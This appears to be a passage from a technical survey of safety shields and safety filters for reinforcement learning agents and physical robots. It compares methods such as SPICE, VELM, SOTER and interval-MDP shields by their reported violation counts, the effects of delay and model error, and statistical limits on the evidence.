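Anderson and colleagues counted violations during training on ten simulated tasks. They compared SPICE with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which has no shield, and with a shield that uses a learned critic to estimate how dangerous an action is in the long run. None of the three had any violations on two simple road tasks. The other eight gave these totals:

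| Task | CPO | Critic shield | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, two-dimensional | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, two-dimensional | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduces violations by an average of 73% compared with the critic shield. They average the ratios of violation counts across tasks, and the reduction falls to about 8% without mountain car and the first obstacle task. In total, SPICE had 4,607 violations across all the tasks and the critic shield had 8,181, a reduction of 44%.

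SPICE's violations rose from 2 in the first obstacle task to 1,861 in the second. In the first task, the obstacle stands to one side and the robot meets it only while exploring. In the second, it blocks the direct route to the goal, so the robot has to steer around it. The car in the racing task also has to drive around an obstacle. These tasks suggest that the fitted model fails when the agent repeatedly approaches a hazard, because a small model error then has more chances to cause a violation, as with the Safety Gym robots.

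Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations for the three tasks where the critic did better. A linear approximation may be too inaccurate, and SPICE checks only the next few steps while the critic estimates long-term danger. The second explanation qualifies their claim that violations can occur only when the model is wrong. Their theorem covers only steps within the horizon, and a shield with a perfect model can still detect a danger too late, as in the *Seaquest* example.

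The totals also include the first round of training, when the agent acts without a shield because SPICE has no model until it has collected some data.

### Formulas checked over the whole task

Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* also attributes SPICE's violations to its linear approximation and short horizon. The paper's method, VELM, replaces both. VELM learns the dynamics by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The formulas can contain the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines.

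A verification program can use an explicit formula to calculate which states the system might reach at each step until the task ends. VELM approximates the agent's neural network with a much simpler controller, then adjusts it until the program can prove it safe in the learned model. All the states this controller might reach form a verified region. The controller takes over whenever the network's action might leave this region, as in Zhu and colleagues' shield, but VELM's proof uses equations derived from data.

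People can inspect these equations. For the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, Wang and Zhu print a formula that differs slightly from the textbook physics. With the rounded coefficients they print, an upright, motionless pole gains a little angular velocity at every step even when nothing pushes the cart, whereas a real pole in perfect balance would stay still.

VELM allows for such errors by adding a margin of ε to every prediction, where ε is the largest error the formula makes on the data collected so far. If the next transition came from the same distribution as N earlier ones, and those had not been used to fit the formula, the chance of a larger error would be 1 in N + 1. With 10,000 recorded transitions, a 200-step episode would then have about a 2% chance of at least one error outside the margin. Most such errors would be harmless, and VELM learns a new formula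 when it finds such an error.

In practice the margin is less reliable than this calculation suggests. The formula was fitted to the same data, which makes its errors look smaller than they would on new data. Each policy update can also take the agent to states unlike those in the data, and the shield limits how much data comes from near the danger. Wang and Zhu prove that the agent is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is the chance that the real next state falls outside the predicted range. To guarantee a 99% chance of safety over 200 steps, δ would have to be at most about 0.005%. The proof does not show how to check that the margin achieves this.

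Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks and trained five agents on each. The first controller acts without a shield because there is no model yet. They report almost no violations after that, and 99.7% fewer unsafe steps overall than with SPICE. They plot the totals instead of listing them, so it is hard to tell how the few remaining violations were spread across the tasks.

The shields' intervention rates show that a poor approximation can make a shield intervene too often or too rarely. On cart-pole, SPICE overrode the agent in 81% of steps, compared with 12% for VELM, but still had far more violations. On the pendulum, SPICE's rate was 0.00, so its shield was practically inactive. Anderson and colleagues recorded 1,211 violations on this task in their own experiments.

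VELM's tasks suit its model class because simulators of carts, cars and pendulums use the kinds of formula that symbolic regression searches for, so a nearly exact formula exists for it to find. A bouncing ball would be much harder to model because its velocity suddenly changes sign, which is difficult to describe with a formula made of smooth operations. One badly predicted bounce could make ε larger than the ball's whole range of speeds, and the verification program would then be unlikely to prove any controller safe.

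### Error bounds that depend on smoothness

A margin based on the largest observed error gives little information about the error in states that the agent has never visited. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) uses a model that includes an error estimate for every state. The model is a form of Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby data and becomes less certain as the data get farther away. In the paper's version, called deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms the states, and the transformed states determine which data count as nearby.

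The program divides the state space into cells and calculates a range for the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. These ranges account for the noise, the size of the cells and the model's estimated error. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges and removes actions until the risk is below its threshold, which Reed and Lahijanian set at 5%. If a cell has no action that meets the threshold, the shield keeps the least risky action.

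The error estimate assumes that the true dynamics belong to a family of functions defined by the model, with a known limit on how sharply they can vary. Data alone cannot confirm this, because a function with a narrow spike between two data points fits the data as well as one without it. The assumption also fails, making the estimate invalid, if the neural network maps two different states to the same point but the real system behaves differently in them, because every function in the family treats those states alike.

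The first tests used an artificial two-dimensional system and 1,000 data points for each action. Reed and Lahijanian simulated a million random starts for 1,000 steps each and found no violations in any of three environments. By the 3/N rule, the violation rate for such starts is at most about three per million, far below the permitted risk of 5%.

The second test used a simulated Earth-observing satellite that fails if its battery runs low or its reaction wheels, which turn it, spin too fast. The model describes the satellite with six numbers, although a full description would need thousands. Every minute, the agent chose at random among 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun or taking images. All satellites without a shield failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because they ran out of power. With the shield, none of 1,000 failed, so the failure rate is at most about 0.3% with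 95% confidence.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result because it covers only the next two steps, or two minutes. Even for that period, the program could not verify any action in 20.4% of the cells. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all future times, the program found no safe actions in any cell. They suspect the cause is their choice of state, which includes how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction. An action that slows a wheel spinning one way speeds up a wheel spinning the other way, so the model has to allow for both results. The probability ranges were wide enough to include this uncertainty, so the incomplete state led to excessive caution.

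Reed and Lahijanian do not report violations during training, although one of the two-dimensional tests used an agent trained to travel back and forth between a reward zone and a charging station. They say more evidence is needed on how such shields interact with learning agents. The data for the satellite came from the simulator, with 125,000 samples for each action, and the theory assumes that samples are independent. Collecting such data from a real satellite would require putting it in many states that might destroy it.

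### Judging actions without predicting motion

The shield of Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu learns from the agent's experience to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, without fitting a dynamics model or predicting the state that an action leads to. It can mislabel an action, but it cannot have a wrong equation of motion or accumulate prediction errors over several steps.

If the designer specifies which states are unsafe, a fitted model can learn how a car brakes on an open road and use this to predict a collision with a wall that the car has never hit. A shield that directly learns which actions are unsafe needs examples of such actions. Anderson and colleagues make the same objection to learned critics, which need data from several unsafe runs. Their results only partly support this objection, because the critic had fewer violations than SPICE in three of the eight tasks where violations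 occurred.

The two kinds of shield also differ in what they must relearn when the environment changes. If someone moves the wall, a shield with a dynamics model needs only the wall's new position. A shield that has learned which actions are unsafe near the old wall may need data from new failures, unless its inputs include the wall's position. Both kinds must relearn if the brakes wear out.

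## Shields on physical robots and vehicles

Worn brakes are only one way a machine can differ from its model. Most of the shields described so far ran in a simulator, often the one that supplied the model, so their tests could not reveal anything the simulator left out. Roboticists call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on hardware the sim-to-real gap. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) lists sensor noise and unrealistic simulators among its causes. Computing delays, slipping feet and people who move unexpectedly can widen the gap further.

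Since 2018, researchers have put shields or similar safety filters on drones, walking robots and a guide robot for blind people, and latent safety filters on robot arms. But most of the failures they counted happened in simulation.

### A safe controller that started too late

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework for programming robots, such as drones, that contain untrusted parts. A fast controller, which may be learned, normally flies the drone. A slower controller, proved safe in advance, is the fallback, and a decision module switches between them.

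The decision module runs once every Δ seconds, and the safe controller runs at least that often. The module switches to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe region within the next 2Δ seconds. A look-ahead of Δ would be too short because up to Δ seconds can pass before the module's next check, and up to Δ more before the safe controller acts. The fast controller regains control once the drone is far enough inside the region to be safe for another 2Δ seconds.

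This argument assumes that every program runs on schedule. The case study also assumed stationary obstacles at known positions, accurate estimates of the drone's state, and no wind.

Desai and colleagues tested the system for 104 hours in Gazebo, a robot simulator, where the drone flew about 1,505 km between random points. Safe controllers took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller in time. About 24% of the switches took effect too late if the 109 excludes the crashes, or 31% if it includes them.

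The drone's average speed was about 4 metres per second. One of the code examples sets Δ to 150 milliseconds, which gives a look-ahead of 0.3 seconds, or 1.2 metres of flight. If the safe controller starts 0.2 seconds late, the drone flies another 0.8 metres before it takes over. The same delay would hardly matter for an empty battery, another hazard in the study, because the charge falls slowly.

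The crashes were simulated, but the delays came from real software running on ordinary operating-system timers. How often such delays would occur on a drone's own computer depends on what else that computer has to do. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees that programs meet their deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they left this to future work. They also flew a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but did not report its flight hours or the number of takeovers or crashes.

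Flying with the safe controller all the time would have avoided the switch but been slower. On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the fast controller alone, 14 seconds with the switching system and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone.

### Acting on old observations

Late information can cause the same kind of crash as a late controller. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop, so a shield that assumes current observations starts braking when it reads a distance of 25 metres to an obstacle. If the reading is 1.5 seconds old, the car has already covered another 15 metres and only 10 remain. It hits the obstacle at

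√(10² − 2 × 2 × 10) ≈ 7.7 metres per second.

With a delay of half a second, the car would still crash at about 4.5 metres per second. The shield's equations, braking figures and safety label are correct, but it applies them to a position the car has already left. To stop the car in time with the longer delay, the shield would have to brake at a reading of 40 metres.

Delayed observations are easier to handle when the obstacle is stationary, because a shield that records its own commands can calculate where the car is now. It cannot calculate what other road users have done since the last observation. The shields in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) therefore calculate every state the world could have reached. They start from the last state received, apply the commands issued since then, and allow for every possible move by others.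 They permit an action only if it is safe from all of these states. In one of the paper's models, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step, so after three steps the pedestrian may be anywhere within 3 metres of the last observed position.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested these shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 seconds. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. In the other, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The researchers made the simulator's standard driver more reckless and built the shield's model to overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking. The shields prevented every collision. With longer delays, they braked earlier and often switched on and off several times during one approach, because the worst case they were designed for did not happen.

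These results show that the repair works, but not how much delay harms an ordinary shield, because Cano Córdoba and colleagues report no test in which a shield designed for current observations received delayed ones. The pessimistic brake model may also have given the shields some room for error beyond the allowance for delay.

Another inaccuracy appeared in the pedestrian tests, where the car occasionally reached a state in which the shield had no safe action available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Their model records positions in steps of 2 metres, but a car accelerating from 9 metres per second covers 4.75 metres in half a second, which the model cannot represent exactly. The car violated no safety rule on these occasions, but the proof no longer applied.

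Allowing for delay makes a shield more restrictive and harder to compute. In a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, a three-step delay reduced the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised interventions from about 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. The pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds to compute without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

The guarantee also holds only up to the longest delay the designer assumed. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels another 5 metres during each additional half-second step of delay. In principle, a designer could treat SOTER's late controllers as a further delay between sensing and acting, but an ordinary operating system sets no upper limit on that delay. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, later added a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking and compared it with automatic emergency braking,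 again in simulation.

### From simulated rooms to real ones

A robot that navigates by camera has to infer the distance to obstacles from images. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to cross furnished rooms using colour images and the distance and direction of the goal. One policy heads for the goal, and a backup policy avoids obstacles. A safety critic predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the predicted gap is too small, the backup policy takes over. Unlike Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, this one checks whether the backup policy can still avoid a collision.

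Training has two stages before the robot enters a real building. In the first, called Sim, the program arranges rooms at random and gradually turns the shield on. In the second, called Lab, the robot trains in more realistic rooms with the shield always active. Despite its name, the Lab stage was also simulated in these experiments.

Hsu and colleagues report up to 77% fewer violations in Lab training and up to 38% fewer in testing than earlier methods whose critics learned from yes-or-no collision labels. The improvement varied widely between settings and was as small as 4% in one. The shield was active throughout the Lab stage, so the remaining violations there cannot come from an early unshielded period, unlike some of those in He and colleagues' grid world.

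Hsu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the critic on distances. With yes-or-no labels, a robot that misses a table by 2 cm gets the same label as one that misses it by a metre. A distance shows that the first robot nearly collided, so the critic can learn from near misses as well as collisions. This weakens the argument that a learner must experience violations, at least for hazards whose distance a simulator can measure, which excludes hazards such as a spilled cup.

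*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses a simulated robot that is simpler than the real one. When checking for collisions in furnished rooms, it represents the robot as a circle with a radius of 25 cm. A leg that swings 5 cm outside the circle can hit a chair without the simulator registering a collision. The two policies also command speeds rather than leg movements. The goal-seeking policy commands 0.5 to 1 metre per second and the backup policy 0.2 to 0.5, so the backup can slow down and turn but cannot stop. If the simulated robot slowed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second instantly, while the real robot took 0.3 seconds to do so at a steady rate, the real robot would travel about 7.5 cm farther than predicted.

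The shield's threshold is a distance, so a designer can increase it to allow for errors of this kind. A designer who expects the robot to overshoot by 10 cm can add 10 cm to the required gap. A wider gap does not help if the critic fails to detect an obstacle, such as a glass door that looks like open space in the image.

Hsu and colleagues ran the policies on the physical robot three times in each of ten indoor spaces and classed each run as a success, a failure or unfinished. Thirty runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. By the 3/N rule, even 30 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10%, and three runs in the same space are probably too similar to count as independent.

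Hsu and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum for average performance and safety in new rooms, which came to between 70% and 90%. The calculation assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so it covers unfamiliar arrangements of furniture, but not kinds of lighting or delays in the legs that never occurred in the Lab.

### A person on the other end of the harness

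A guide robot has to protect a user whose movements it does not control. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari et al., 2023) describes a four-legged robot with a rigid harness for the user to hold. The robot's shield predicts where the robot and the user will be one step after each possible action. It draws the smallest convex outline that contains both bodies before and after the step, and blocks the action if the lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an obstacle inside it.

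The simplest way to predict the user's position is to assume a fixed offset from the robot, as if the harness had no give. Kim and colleagues recorded three blind or visually impaired people and six sighted people walking with the robot, and found that users follow with a lag. Their own model calculates

next offset = α × (offset just after the robot moves) + (1 − α) × usual offset,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the user keeps up perfectly. A larger α means a slower response.

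When fitted to each person separately, this model had a 16% smaller error than the fixed offset. With one set of values for everybody, its error was 43% larger than with individual values and exceeded that of the fixed offset fitted to each person. A shield tuned to one user may therefore check the wrong patch of floor for another. Kim and colleagues add that the model predicts poorly when the user does something unusual, such as stopping to chat.

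They tested the shield in simulation with ideal and noisy sensors. In training, they multiplied the probability of each unsafe action by a suppression factor, where 1 leaves the probability unchanged and 0 blocks the action. In tests, the shield was either off or blocked unsafe actions completely.

| Factor in training | Shield in tests | Ideal sensors: episodes without collision | Ideal sensors: collisions per episode | Noisy sensors: episodes without collision | Noisy sensors: collisions per episode |
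|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shield) | Off | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |
| 1 (no shield) | On | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | On | 88% | 1.80 | 64% | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | On | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | On | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |

For agents trained without a shield, turning the shield on during testing reduced collisions by 83% with ideal sensors but by only 20% with noisy ones. Noise can make the shield place an obstacle outside the danger zone. If an obstacle lies 3 cm inside the zone and the lidar's error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, a single laser ray will place it outside about 27% of the time. If four rays hit the obstacle and their errors are independent, all four will place it outside about 0.6% of the time. The shield is therefore most likely to miss thin objects such as chair legs, because fewer rays hit them. The noise also affected the agent, which steered by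 the lidar and a depth camera, so the shield's errors don't explain the whole difference.

Some of the other differences in the table may be due to chance. The unshielded agent did better with noisy sensors than with ideal ones, which is hard to explain as an effect of noise. All the figures are multiples of 1/50, which suggests 50 test episodes per setting. If so, the gap between 72% and 84% with noisy sensors is six episodes. The collision averages are even less stable because collisions came in clusters. With noisy sensors and a factor of 0.1, the episodes with any collisions had about 13 each, perhaps because the robot or the user was stuck against an obstacle.

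Some collisions remained even with ideal sensors, so noise cannot explain them. Kim and colleagues point out that the shield can fail even in simulation because the lidar has blind spots. The shield also checks only one step ahead, so some of these collisions may have become unavoidable before it detected them.

In the physical tests, a sighted person wearing an eye mask followed the robot along three indoor routes of 146, 130 and 121 metres. There were no collisions, although the robot sometimes had to sidestep to keep the person away from walls and obstacles. Kim and colleagues describe two real scenes, one with curtains and one with large boxes, in which the agent got past the obstacles only with the shield.

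### Pushes, slips and landings

A walking robot can fall over without hitting anything. The risk depends on how its feet grip and how hard they land, which are difficult to simulate accurately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, the study that Google Research's article introduces, a recovery policy takes control when the learning policy violates a safety constraint. The learning policy resumes control when no further violation is expected. Across four tasks, including walking with the feet close together and balancing on two legs, the simulated robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with the comparison methods. The gains on the physical robot included a 34% improvement in energy efficiency, which doesn't measure safety.

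Other researchers train the backup policy against an opponent that pushes the robot. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a version that assumes the worst disturbance at every step. At run time, the method calculates which states the robot could reach over a limited number of steps and guarantees safety over those steps. Its developers tested it on a small robot car with uncertain dynamics.

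The opponent's pushes also stand in for unmodelled errors. If the model omits a 2 kg load on the robot's back, the load acts like an extra downward push of about 20 newtons while the robot stands still. A backup policy that can withstand any push of up to 30 newtons can handle this error. But if the robot lands from a jump and its body slows at twice the acceleration of gravity, the same load presses down with nearly 60 newtons, which is more than any push the policy trained against.

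In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has to jump across a gap 25 cm wide while a trained opponent pushes its body with up to 30 newtons of force, in any direction and at any point. These pushes are meant to narrow the sim-to-real gap, and the method was also tried on the physical robot. The safety measure combines the body's height above the ground, its tilt and the force of any contact other than by the feet.

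With one of the comparison filters, the robot often crossed the gap but then failed while landing or steadying itself. That filter's safety requirement ended when the robot reached the far side, which resembles having too short a horizon. The new filter requires the robot to remain safe after landing, and had a significantly higher success rate.

*MAGICS* (2024) tested a safety filter on a Go2 robot while people tugged at it. The filter was meant to keep the robot upright using only motion sensors, joint positions and signals from the feet. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds of the test, under forces that peaked above 120 newtons. This is direct evidence that the filter can cope with large forces on real hardware, but the test was too short to rule out an average of one fall about every eight seconds under similar tugging.

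Unlike a push, slippery ground weakens the robot's own response. Many filters choose only a speed and a direction and leave the leg movements to a separate walking controller. If the feet slip, the robot may slide towards the obstacle even when the filter commands the correct turn. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) examines whether a single filter can adapt to unknown obstacles, uneven ground and slippery surfaces, in simulation and on a physical Unitree Go1. It combines the filter with several planners and walking controllers, which matters because how well the fallback action works depends on the controller that carries it out.

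### Missing hours and missing counts

The 2021 review *Safe Learning in Robotics* sorts experiments into abstract numerical examples, robot simulations and tests on real robots. The crash count for SOTER, the violations in Lab training, the guide robot's collision rates and the 48.6% reduction in falls all come from robot simulations. They measure how a shield performs under errors that the experimenters put into a simulator or that arose within it. They don't measure how often a physical robot fails because its simulator was wrong.

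Some studies give no counts even for their simulations. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) adapted the SOTER framework to ROS, a widely used robotics platform, and tested it with a simulated drone and a pair of simulated wheeled robots. The paper concludes that the system ensures safety, but does not report hours of operation, takeovers by the safety controller, or crashes. The monitor checks whether the next few points on the planned route are dangerous, so a robot that swings wide between two safe points could still hit something. The lack of reported crashes can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because the paper does not give the distance the robots travelled.

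A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, such as hours or distance. The guide robot completed three routes totalling 397 metres without a collision, so the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of about 7.6 collisions per kilometre. The simulated SOTER drone crashed once every 44 km, and the guide robot's true rate could be far higher or far lower than that. Showing with 95% confidence that the guide robot collides less than once every 44 km would require about 133 km of walking without a collision, which would take 37 hours at 1 metre per second.

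Even then, the comparison would be unfair, because travelling a kilometre along an empty corridor tests a shield less than travelling a metre beside a staircase does. The number of takeovers helps to correct for this. SOTER's 109 rescues show that the drone got into danger about once an hour, and together with the crashes, they show how often the fallback failed when needed. A hardware test with no collisions and no takeovers would give little evidence about the shield. Human helpers can also distort the count, because a robot appears safer than it is if somebody catches it when it stumbles and the experimenters leave out that run.

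A count of failures is also more useful when the log records what the shield did just before each one. If Desai and colleagues had recorded only that the drone hit a building, an error in the model of its flight would have been the obvious explanation. They also knew that the decision module had already ordered the switch, so they could trace the crashes to the controller starting too late.

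## Shields that allow for uncertain probabilities

Probabilities estimated from test runs always contain some error, but most of the probabilistic shields described so far treated them as exact. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield instead used a range for each probability and assumed the worst value in that range. In 2026 several research groups applied the same idea to agents that learn in finite MDPs.

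Suppose the available data put the crash risk of an action somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield, usually called "robust", assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the cautious shield has blocked an action that was within the limit, and if it is 28%, the optimistic shield lets the agent exceed the limit. More trials would show whether the risk is above 20%, but the cautious shield prevents them. Brorholt and colleagues use these figures in their 2026 paper on adaptive shielding to introduce the conflict between safety and exploration.

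### From counts to a worst case

A common way to turn counts into a range is Hoeffding's inequality. If a program has observed an action N times, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probability of a given outcome is within

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the observed frequency. If a drone has met four gusts in 100 flights and δ is 5%, η is about 14 percentage points, so the true probability of a gust could be anything from 0 to about 18%.

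A shield relies on many probabilities at once, and a single bad range may let a dangerous action through. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants to be 90% sure that every range is right, the program divides the 10% chance of error equally among the transitions, which makes δ 0.01%. With 100 flights, η then grows to 22 points. Reducing it to 2.2 points takes 10,000 observations of each action.

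The resulting model is an interval MDP, which gives a range instead of a single number for each transition probability. The program calculates risks backwards from the unsafe states, as before, but at each step it chooses the probabilities within the ranges that add up to 1 and make the risk as high as possible. For example, an action might lead to a crash (0 to 10%), a drift towards a wall (10% to 40%) or clear air (60% to 80%). If a drifting drone has a 50% chance of crashing later, the worst case is a 10% crash, a 30% drift and 60% clear air, for a total risk of 25%. The drift cannot reach 40% in this case because the crash takes up 10% and clear air at least 60%.

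If every range contains the true probability, the worst-case risk is never lower than the true risk. The shield may then block some safe actions, but it cannot classify a risky action as safe.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows the possible successors of every action but not their probabilities. A missing successor, the most harmful kind of model error, therefore cannot occur in their experiments. The program counts transitions while the agent trains, then re-estimates the model and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield is cautious and limits the risk to 5% over the next 100 steps. There are five simulated tasks:

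- Aircraft: the agent's plane must keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random. The agent's plane sometimes fails to follow instructions.
- Antlion: an ant has to get around a predator to reach a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
- Sinkholes: the agent chooses among several goals with different rewards and must avoid holes.
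- Crossroads: the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.
- Gravity: the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

The default estimator starts from a wide range for each probability and narrows it as data arrive, instead of using Hoeffding's inequality. If the starting range is roughly 0 to 100% and the data do not contradict it, the default settings amount to adding ten imaginary observations. The outcome occurs in all ten when calculating the upper end of the range, and in none when calculating the lower end. Four gusts in 100 flights then give a range of 4/110 to 14/110, or 3.6% to 12.7%.

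These ranges are narrower than Hoeffding's but are not guaranteed to contain the true probability. After 10,000 flights, the range would be only 0.1 percentage points wide, while chance typically shifts an observed frequency of 4% by about 0.2 percentage points. The true value would therefore often lie just outside the range. One such error has little effect, but many can accumulate when a shield looks 100 steps ahead.

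If no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest available. Given three actions with risks of 12%, 12.6% and 20%, it allows the first two. At the start of training, when there is no data, most actions have a worst-case risk close to 100%. These risks are so similar that the shield can allow almost all of the actions. In most of the tasks, the first 1,000 episodes were therefore probably much less restricted than the word "cautious" suggests.

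Brorholt and colleagues also let the agent ignore the shield at times during training. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking an action at random from all those available, including ones the shield forbids. The shield cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent has hardly tried, and these random steps supply the missing data. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random steps to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, which kept it from discovering better routes in antlion and gravity.

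This leaves some training steps unprotected, about one in each 20-step aircraft episode. These steps do not affect the results below, which describe the final policies without random exploration.

### Large gains in two tasks and none in a third

Each figure is an average over 100 training runs. Brorholt and colleagues calculated the risk of each final policy from the true model instead of counting crashes, so the percentages contain no sampling error from test episodes.

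| Task | Unsafe episodes without shield | Unsafe episodes with default shield | Reward without shield | Reward with default shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.3% | 8.3% | 14.36 | 14.89 |
| Antlion | 9.0% | 4.5% | 6.62 | 5.27 |
| Sinkholes | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65.62 | 57.05 |
| Crossroads | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
| Gravity | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |

The shield made the greatest difference where unsafe behavior earned high rewards. In crossroads and gravity, the extra reward outweighed the penalties that unshielded agents received for violations.

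In the gravity task, the shield with the exact model left 4.5% of episodes unsafe, slightly more than the shield with estimated probabilities. The remaining violations therefore do not indicate a bad model, since correct probabilities would have permitted about as many. Uncertainty instead reduced the reward, from 19.86 with the exact model to 8.27 with the estimated one.

In the aircraft task, the shielded agents were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above both the 5% limit and the 7.3% recorded without a shield. The shield clearly did not help, but the results are only weak evidence that it did harm, because the one-point difference is small and there is no measure of how much the final policies varied.

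### How a cautious shield can hold an agent on a risky route

Brorholt and colleagues attribute the aircraft result to uneven data. The agent visits profitable states more often, so their ranges become narrow, while the ranges of rarely visited states stay wide. A shield that uses the worst case in each range therefore rates the familiar states as safer. If the first good route the agent finds is imperfect, the shield later forces the agent to stay on it, even if a safer but barely explored route exists.

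Suppose that 80 of 1,000 flights along route A and one of 20 flights along route B were unsafe. With ten imaginary unsafe flights added to each, the worst-case risks are 90/1,010, or 8.9%, for route A and 11/30, or 37%, for route B. Neither meets the 5% limit, so the fallback rule allows only route A. If the true risk of route B is 5%, the agent would need about 180 flights along it before the shield allowed it as well, but the shield blocks those flights except for the occasional random step.

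Both ranges in this example contain the true risk, but the shield still makes the wrong choice because it compares a well-measured risk with a poorly measured one and always prefers the well-measured one. This problem is most severe when the shield relies on its fallback, as it did most of the time in the aircraft task. The model also improved most slowly in that task, because the other plane's random movements take more data to learn than a fixed obstacle.

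An optimistic shield instead lets the agent try unfamiliar states until the data show that they are dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues note that robust estimates did not always lead to safer policies.

Using a single estimate instead of a range does not necessarily give a compromise between the range's two ends. The single-number estimator adds nine imaginary observations of every possible next state. An untried action that leads either to safety or to a crash starts with an estimated risk of 50%, and after four crashes in 100 trials the estimate is still 11%. In the antlion task, an agent behind a shield with this estimator hardly left the area around its starting point.

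### Updating the shield more or less often

If more data make the model better, frequent updates might be expected to make the agent safer. The experiments do not bear this out.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe | Antlion: unsafe | Sinkholes: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | −2.32 |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.95 |
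| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 11.02 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 12.92 |

In crossroads, every setting gave 0% unsafe episodes. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single setting is best for all tasks.

The update interval also determines how long the agent trains before the first update. With an update every 250 episodes, the agent explores fairly freely for only 250 episodes before the shield starts to favour familiar routes, whereas an interval of 2,000 episodes gives it eight times as long to find a good route.

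This could explain why results in the two tasks moved in opposite directions. In the aircraft task, an early update may have fixed the agent on a route that was riskier than necessary. In gravity, it may have fixed the agent on a harmless route that earned nothing, which would fit the negative reward under the most frequent updates. The 0% there would then be because the agent stayed away from the checkpoints. Varying the first update separately from the later ones could test this explanation.

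### Changing the horizon

Brorholt and colleagues also varied how far ahead the shield looked, with updates every 1,000 episodes.

| Horizon (steps) | Aircraft: unsafe | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
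| 200 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, the shield had no effect with horizons of up to 75 steps but eliminated the risk with a horizon of 100. The agent's only real decision comes at the start, so the shield's horizon must reach from there to the danger. If the risk were spread evenly along the road, 40.1% over 100 steps would be about 0.5% per step. The total would exceed the 5% limit after 11 steps, so a shield with a 25-step horizon would have blocked the road. Most of the danger therefore probably comes after step 75.

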